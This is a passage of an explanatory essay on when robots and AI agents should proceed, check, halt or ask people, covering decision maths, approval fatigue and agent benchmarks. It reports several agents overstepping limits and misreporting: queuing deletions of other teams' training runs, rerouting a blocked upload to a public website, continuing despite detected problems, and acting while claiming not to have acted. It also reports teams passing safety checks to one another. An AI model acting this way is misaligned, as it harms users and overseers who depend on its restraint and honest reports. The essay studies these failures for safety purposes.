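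Two neural networks control the robot. Every three seconds, the first processes the five latest camera images and produces the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also produces a possible correction, such as moving the right arm to the right, and a flag that determines which of the two instructions goes to the second network. The second network turns that instruction into movement.

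The *SRT-H* project page (2025) shows the robot making three corrections. In one, the clip applier closes in on both tubes and the robot redirects it to one. In another, the applier overshoots its target, and in the third, the gripper misses the gallbladder. ZME Science reports an average of about six corrections per procedure.

The flag was right 95% of the time, the choice of correction 70% of the time, and the next step 97% of the time. If the robot had only one attempt at each of its 17 steps, with an independent 97% chance of choosing correctly, it would complete them all about 60% of the time, so being able to reconsider every three seconds was probably important.

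The robot learned to correct itself from training data in which people deliberately put the instruments in bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrated how to recover. It therefore learned to recognise when an instrument was in the wrong place relative to a tube, but nothing in the published descriptions suggests that it learned to recognise when the tube itself was the wrong one.

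The training data offer little opportunity for that mistake. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes 34 pig gallbladders. People dissected each one until it showed the critical view of safety, so both tubes were already exposed when recording began. The researchers excluded about 10% of the tissue because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. They labelled the remaining structures the "left tube", typically the cystic duct, and the "right tube", typically the cystic artery.

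The cystic duct also had an open end, which the researchers clamped to stop bile from running out. The duct was apparently no longer connected to the main duct, so there may have been no common bile duct for the robot to confuse it with. Hansen and colleagues describe only the training tissue, and the eight test gallbladders may have been prepared differently. But a robot that learned from these recordings could perform the task correctly by finding the tube on the left.

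The result is still an impressive demonstration of movement and recovery, because the robot can notice a poorly placed clip applier and try again. But the robot starts after the part of the operation where surgeons make their most serious mistakes, so the result doesn't show that it can do that part.

Later work improves how such robots are tested and monitored but doesn't fill this gap. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) evaluates surgical robot software in video generated by a world model, which is safer and easier to repeat than testing on tissue. Its scoring rules for the first clip require the clip to stay on the "left tube (cystic duct)", so they too identify the duct by its position. The detector by Huang and colleagues needs no staged failures, but it monitors how the robot carries out a movement, not whether it has the right target.

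In July 2026, surgeons controlled humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from live pigs (Cockerill, 2026, *World First*). The operations therefore provide no evidence that a robot can identify the ducts by itself. Researchers could test this by giving an autonomous robot tissue in which the left tube is the common bile duct and seeing whether it refuses to clip.

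## When should an agent proceed, check again, stop or ask a person?

Before any action it can't undo, an agent should check that it has the right target, however confident it is. If the check suggests a problem, the agent should usually stop and ask someone, because a wrong deletion does far more harm than a delay. Agents don't yet do this reliably, and in tests they often detect a problem and continue anyway. Human approval also becomes unreliable when it's required for every step, because people soon approve almost anything.

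### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an agent is about to act on a belief, such as that it has the test copy of a database open. The belief is wrong with probability *p*, and acting on a wrong belief does harm *L*. A check takes effort *c* and catches a share *s* of wrong beliefs, but it also raises a false alarm for a share *f* of correct ones. After any alarm the agent halts, which causes a loss *h* in delay and somebody's time. *L*, *c* and *h* are measured in the same units.

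Without the check, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected cost is

$$c + p\,[\,s h + (1-s)L\,] + (1-p) f h$$

The check pays when this total is smaller than *pL*, which simplifies to

$$p\,s\,(L-h) > c + (1-p)\,f\,h$$

The left side is the loss the agent avoids by halting when its belief is wrong. The right side is the loss from checking plus the loss from halting when the belief is right.

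In an invented example, *L* = 1,000, *h* = 5, *c* = 0.5, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05. If *p* is 0.003, close to the rate of major injury in gallbladder surgery, the left side is 2.69 and the right side is 0.75. The check is clearly worth making, since it reduces the expected loss per action from 3.00 to 1.06.

As with the surgeon, the agents that most need the check are the least likely to run it. If an overconfident agent puts *p* at 0.0001, it estimates that the check would reduce the expected loss by only 0.09 while adding 0.75, so it skips the check. The true risk is still 0.003, so each skipped check raises the expected loss by 1.94.

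With these figures, the check is worth doing unless *p* is below about 1 in 1,200. An agent's operators would need a record of about 3,600 such actions without an error to show with 95% confidence that *p* is that low. Few operators will have such a record for a new agent, or for an existing agent in a new setting.

It is usually easier to judge how bad a mistake would be than how likely it is. If the agent could reverse the action at a loss of only 10, the check would reduce the expected loss by 0.01 but add 0.75, so it wouldn't be worth running. This is a good reason to base checks on whether an action can be undone, not just on the agent's confidence. But the agent has to judge *L* by what the command could do to the wrong target. If it wrongly believes it is deleting a test copy and judges *L* by that belief, it will get both *L* and *p* wrong. A rule that requires a check before every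 bulk deletion avoids this problem.

Such a rule need not slow agents down much. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and checking just those would mean 80 checks in 10,000 actions. But Claude judged each action in isolation, so the figure may miss steps that are harmless individually but hard to reverse together.

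### What to do after an alarm

In 10,000 actions with *p* at 0.003, the agent has the wrong target 30 times, and the check catches 27 of these. It also raises about 499 false alarms among the 9,970 correct actions, so only about 5% of the alarms are real. Checking only irreversible actions reduces the false alarms to about four, but the share that are real stays at 5% unless the check improves.

An alarm that is wrong 19 times out of 20 is still worth acting on when the possible loss is this large. The table shows how the evidence changes the expected loss from going ahead, while the loss from halting is 5.

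| Evidence so far | Chance the belief is wrong | Expected loss from acting |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.3% | 3.0 |
| One check, passed | 0.03% | 0.3 |
| One check, alarm | 5.1% | 51 |
| Alarm, then a pass on an equally good second check | 0.57% | 5.7 |
| Alarms from both checks | 49% | 494 |

Proceeding without a check has a lower expected loss than asking a person every time, and checking first has a lower expected loss than either. The agent can proceed if the check passes but should halt if it raises an alarm, because proceeding would then have ten times the expected loss of halting.

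Checking again helps only if the result could change the decision. If the second check is only as good as the first, proceeding after it passes has an expected loss of 5.7, still slightly more than the 5 for halting. The agent should therefore halt whatever the second check finds, and has no reason to run it. With a second check that catches 99% of errors, as reading the server's name might, the agent does better to run it after the first alarm and halt only if it also raises an alarm. The expected loss is then about 1.5, compared with 5 for halting at once.

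These figures apply only if the two checks make independent errors. When the same model looks at the same screen twice, its errors are usually correlated, and a pass on the second look is then much weaker evidence that the first was right.

### People who approve almost everything

Alarm fatigue sets in when people see so many needless alarms that they stop paying attention. Agents that ask too often cause the same problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users who tired of this could confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that takes work to set up, or switch off the prompts, which is unsafe in most situations.

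In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most of Claude Code's approval prompts with software that reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the tests behind this decision. Users had been approving 97% of the prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.7% if 0.3% of the commands were wrong.

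Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 (13.6%), and the software blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the software's rate stayed the same.

With the invented figures above, a check has to catch at least 25% of errors to be worth running. By that measure, a prompt is not worth showing if people who see it catch 13.6% of errors. Adding human review to the software would hardly have helped, since people caught only six of the 116 commands that the software missed.

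The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real users may be more careful. The comparison included only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the software blocks safe ones. Anthropic also sells the product, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People seem to engage with some requests. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single commands. Users may disagree more often about plans, which involve taste as well as safety. But plans also come up less often and give users a real choice.

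### Deferring to someone else

An agent abstains when it declines to act, and defers when it escalates the decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simple threshold for deferring. If *q* is the agent's chance of being right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*L* and asking costs *h*. The agent should therefore ask whenever

$$q < 1 - \frac{h}{L}$$

This is the same rule as the one for checks, for a check that is free (*c* = 0), catches every error (*s* = 1) and always halts the agent (*f* = 1). If *L* is 1,000 and *h* is 5, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.5% sure.

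The threshold works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that any constant bias toward overconfidence or underconfidence raises the expected loss. They also tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, telling each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in that situation. GPT-5-mini proceeded more often than not once the rule's accuracy passed 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so only above 91%. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted how readily it asked a person.

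The models' estimates of their own accuracy were also unreliable, and were too high in 66% of the combinations of model and situation. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 percentage points too low in one situation and 27 too high in another.

Telling a model the penalties helped mainly if it also had time to reason. When a wrong answer was penalised four times as heavily as asking, the small model Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time. This rose to 64% when it was told the penalties and to 79% when it could also reason at length. Training on worked examples of the calculation taught it to compare the penalties, and it then chose correctly almost every time, even on a kind of decision it had not practised. But it had not learned to judge its own reliability. The prompt still supplied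 the accuracy figure, and without it the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%.

Using this threshold also means assuming that the person is always right. In the experiment with dangerous commands, people were right 13.6% of the time. If 5.1% of alarms are real, asking a perfect reviewer prevents a loss of 51 on average and adds a loss of 5, but asking one who catches 13.6% of the real alarms prevents a loss of only about 7. Researchers who work on "learning to defer" instead train a system to send cases to a human expert, ideally the cases on which the expert does better than the system, since a case that is hard for the agent can be just as hard for the person.

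An agent must also decide when to ask for help. If it waits, it learns more about how the task is going, but it may waste effort or do damage in the meantime. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats this as an optimal stopping problem. A small model keeps updating its estimate of the probability that it will eventually succeed, and hands over to a stronger model when doing so has the better expected result. In simulations, the method failed when the small model's estimates were badly calibrated, as the theory predicts.

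### Robots that ask for help

A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave may find a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a method called KnowNo that decides when such a robot should ask:

1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option *y* a score *f*(*y*) between 0 and 1.
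3. The program keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to a person, who picks one or halts the robot.

As with the surgical robot's failure detector, the researchers set the threshold from sorted scores, a method called conformal prediction. The scores here measure how far the right step fell short of 1 in each of 400 scenarios. With *q̂* as the cut-off for an acceptable failure rate of ε, the robot keeps the set

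$$C = \{\,y : f(y) \ge 1-\hat q\,\}$$

If new scenarios resemble the 400, the set contains the right step at least 1 − ε of the time. This holds even if the model's scores are poorly calibrated, but the sets then get bigger and the robot asks more often. For a task with several steps, the researchers used the lowest score that any right step received, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

| | Sorting toy food | Kitchen robot |
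|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Right plan, with help | 76% | 87% |
| Right plan, without help | 41% | 62% |
| Task completed, with help | 74% | 76% |
| Attempts in which the robot asked | 92% | 67% |

The plans met their targets, but the robots asked for help most of the time. The kitchen robot also failed to carry out some correct plans, and the guarantee doesn't cover those failures.

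KnowNo doesn't cover misidentification either. It works when an instruction is ambiguous, but Ren and colleagues assume that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly and that the person answers faithfully. Suppose the robot's camera software labels the metal bowl as plastic and misses the other bowl. The text given to the model then lists only one suitable bowl, so the set contains one option and the robot puts the metal bowl in the microwave without asking.

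A stricter target makes the robot ask for help even more often. A failure rate of 0.5%, as in the worked example, needs at least 199 calibration scenarios and a threshold low enough to admit almost any plausible option. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) tries to reduce these requests by training the language model to produce smaller sets of options. The method penalises the model when a wrong option passes the threshold alongside the right one. It applies no penalty when the right option is missing, because the model must first become more accurate. The robot needed less help than with other training methods, and the guarantee still held because the researchers recalibrated the threshold after training.

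*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes other work that separates uncertainty due to ambiguity from uncertainty due to difficulty. The distinction affects whom an agent should ask. For example, the person who gave the instruction can say which bowl they meant but may not know how to grip it.

Many newer robots use models that produce movements directly instead of choosing from a list of steps, and a movement can go wrong gradually. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small network to detect when a robot needed help, using changes in the uncertainty of the robot model's output. Experts had labelled each step of the training runs. On familiar tasks, the network classified about 89% of steps correctly, compared with 48% for a conformal threshold. Both caught around 80% of the steps where the robot needed help, but only a third of the conformal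 threshold's alarms were correct, compared with 80% of the network's.

When the researchers moved the objects or added new ones, the conformal guarantee no longer held because the new scenes differed from the calibration data. The threshold still caught most of the problems but raised many false alarms, and the network also performed worse. This drop in reliability came in unfamiliar settings, where a robot most needs to know when to ask a person.

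### Do agents stop when they should?

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was sound and the other contained a single reason not to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting evidence. A model passed a pair only if it acted on the sound task and refused or asked a question on the other, so a model that always acted or always refused would score zero.

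The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, models handled 81% of the sound tasks correctly and 59% of the others. Newer models may do better, but a model's ability to do tasks was a weak predictor of its ability to hold back. From one generation to the next, the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining, while the Claude and Gemini models improved at abstaining.

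Some of the problems came to light only during the work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent went ahead even though one of its tools had given it the evidence. The models were also no more careful when a task would change something (they abstained correctly 59% of the time) than when it only asked for information (62%). Developers therefore can't rely on an agent to be more cautious when the stakes are higher, which is another reason to build the check for irreversible actions into the software around it.

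In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between noticing a problem and stopping. In one task, the agent had to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 impossible tasks (84%) but responded properly in only 26 (41%). A proper response meant formally abandoning the task for the right reason without inventing a result, so some failures were less serious than going ahead with the task.

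The researchers then let software rewrite the program around the model, including its prompts and stopping rules, but not the model itself. Rewarding only correct stops raised the score from 45% to 94% on the tasks used to develop the program. On new customer-service tasks, a program produced the same way stopped correctly no more often than the original, and its success on feasible tasks fell from 59% to 28%. Rewarding both stopping and finishing avoided that loss, but the gain in correct stops on new tasks was too small to be convincing.

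Agents also have trouble judging when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 programming and database tasks. People removed three to five pieces of information from each task or made them unclear. The agent could ask a simulated colleague about these gaps, most of which became apparent only after it had started work. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information. When it had to ask, it solved 39%, the best result of the four models, and no model solved more than 10% of the programming tasks.

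The score is harsh because a task needs every gap filled. An agent with a 60% chance of noticing each of four gaps would notice all four only 13% of the time. The agents' questions show more clearly what went wrong. On database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14% of the gaps and usually guessed the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59% of them, but almost two thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues capture both faults in one score, the harmonic mean of the share of gaps covered and the share of questions that were relevant. An agent that covered four of five gaps but asked 50 questions would score only 14.5%. Training a smaller model on a version of this score improved its questions and its results, including on the kind of task it hadn't trained on.

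Anthropic reports that in everyday use, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It stopped to get approval before an action in 11% of cases.

Users also changed how they supervised Claude as they gained experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which works only if mistakes unfold slowly enough for someone to notice. These data come from late 2025 and early 2026, and they don't show whether Claude stopped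 at the right moments.

### When every agent leaves the check to another

Companies increasingly split a job among several agents. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) found that such teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethical ones. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) looked for the cause.

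In one task, agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but doing both was impossible with the data they had. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

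Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, so they discovered less often that it missed patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to fix it. Some agents explained the problem away or treated it as another agent's job. After Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for testing, discovery and repair, the average gap between single agents and teams shrank by 84%.

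This is good evidence that teams dropped the check, but weaker evidence that dropping it caused the whole gap. The model that labelled the agents' behaviour was given the outcome of each run, which may have biased its labels. On a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviour explained much less of the gap. All the agents were Claude models.

Naming one programmer as safety lead, with a duty to test the whole system and authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. A written safety specification from the manager raised it by 15. Using both raised it by 32 and was the only remedy that worked reliably across models. Making every programmer responsible for safety did not close the gap, nor did having them review one another's work or report concerns to the manager.

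Other agents can also make a bad action look acceptable. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real cyberattack in which an agent reasoned that it should carry on because its peers were doing the same.

### What a safe stop leaves behind

An agent has stopped safely if a person can still continue or undo the work and nothing gets worse while the agent waits for an answer. Stopping alone may not achieve this. Seven of the models that Liu and colleagues tested cancelled a traveller's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, so stopping at that point left the traveller with no flight.

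The cost of halting, *h*, therefore depends on when the agent stops. It might be 5 before the cancellation and 500 afterwards. At 500, the check would save 1.35 on average but cost 25.4, mostly because false alarms would strand the traveller needlessly. The agent should look for a new seat before cancelling, while halting still does little harm. More generally, it should gather information and do the reversible steps before the first irreversible one.

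Some tasks have no natural stopping point. An agent that halts while moving customer records between two databases may leave half in each. Programmers can avoid this with a transaction, which makes all the changes take effect together or not at all. A physical robot needs a resting position that is safe in its surroundings, and the Cruise robotaxi could not safely reach the side of the road.

When an agent stops, it must also stop any work it has already started or queued. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have ended other teams' training runs. Reviewing software caught the commands before they ran. If Claude had stopped a little later without clearing the queue, the deletions could still have run.

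An agent may still pursue the same goal another way after one command is blocked. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public website instead, and the software blocked that too. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, but if the action is irreversible, one block may be enough reason to ask.

Finally, the agent has to report the stop truthfully. On tasks that Liu and colleagues designed to be refused, agents stopped without explaining why in 18% of runs, so a user might not know that anything was wrong. In a further 2.6%, they acted and then claimed they hadn't, which is more dangerous because the user has no reason to look for damage. A log of the agent's actions is more reliable than its own account.

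### What the person needs to see

Suppose the office agent asks its administrator, "Delete all customer records?" The administrator knows about the request to empty the test copy and says yes. Nothing in the question identifies which copy the agent is about to empty, so the administrator can't catch the mistake and the approval adds no protection.

The agent could instead report that the request was for the test copy, that the server has the live copy's name, that the latest order arrived four minutes ago, and that it knows of no backup. The administrator would see the conflict at once. The message is useful because it presents the request alongside evidence from outside the agent's world model and shows the harm a mistake would do.

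The request to a person should also state what the agent has already done and what will happen if nobody replies. If a delay is harmless, the agent should stay stopped. If waiting is dangerous, the team needs to choose the fallback in advance, because the person may not answer in time, as in the Cruise collision.

An agent that stops also has to give the right reason. Chen and colleagues count a stop as correct only if the agent names the true obstacle. If the records never existed but the agent blames a missing password, it will send someone to find the password and then try again.

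A person can answer a request faster if the agent offers a few choices, as KnowNo does with its list of remaining steps. But the list reflects what the agent believes, so it should include a "none of these" option. The agent should also present the evidence before its own conclusion, as a surgeon should when consulting a colleague, although nobody seems to have tested which order works better for agents.
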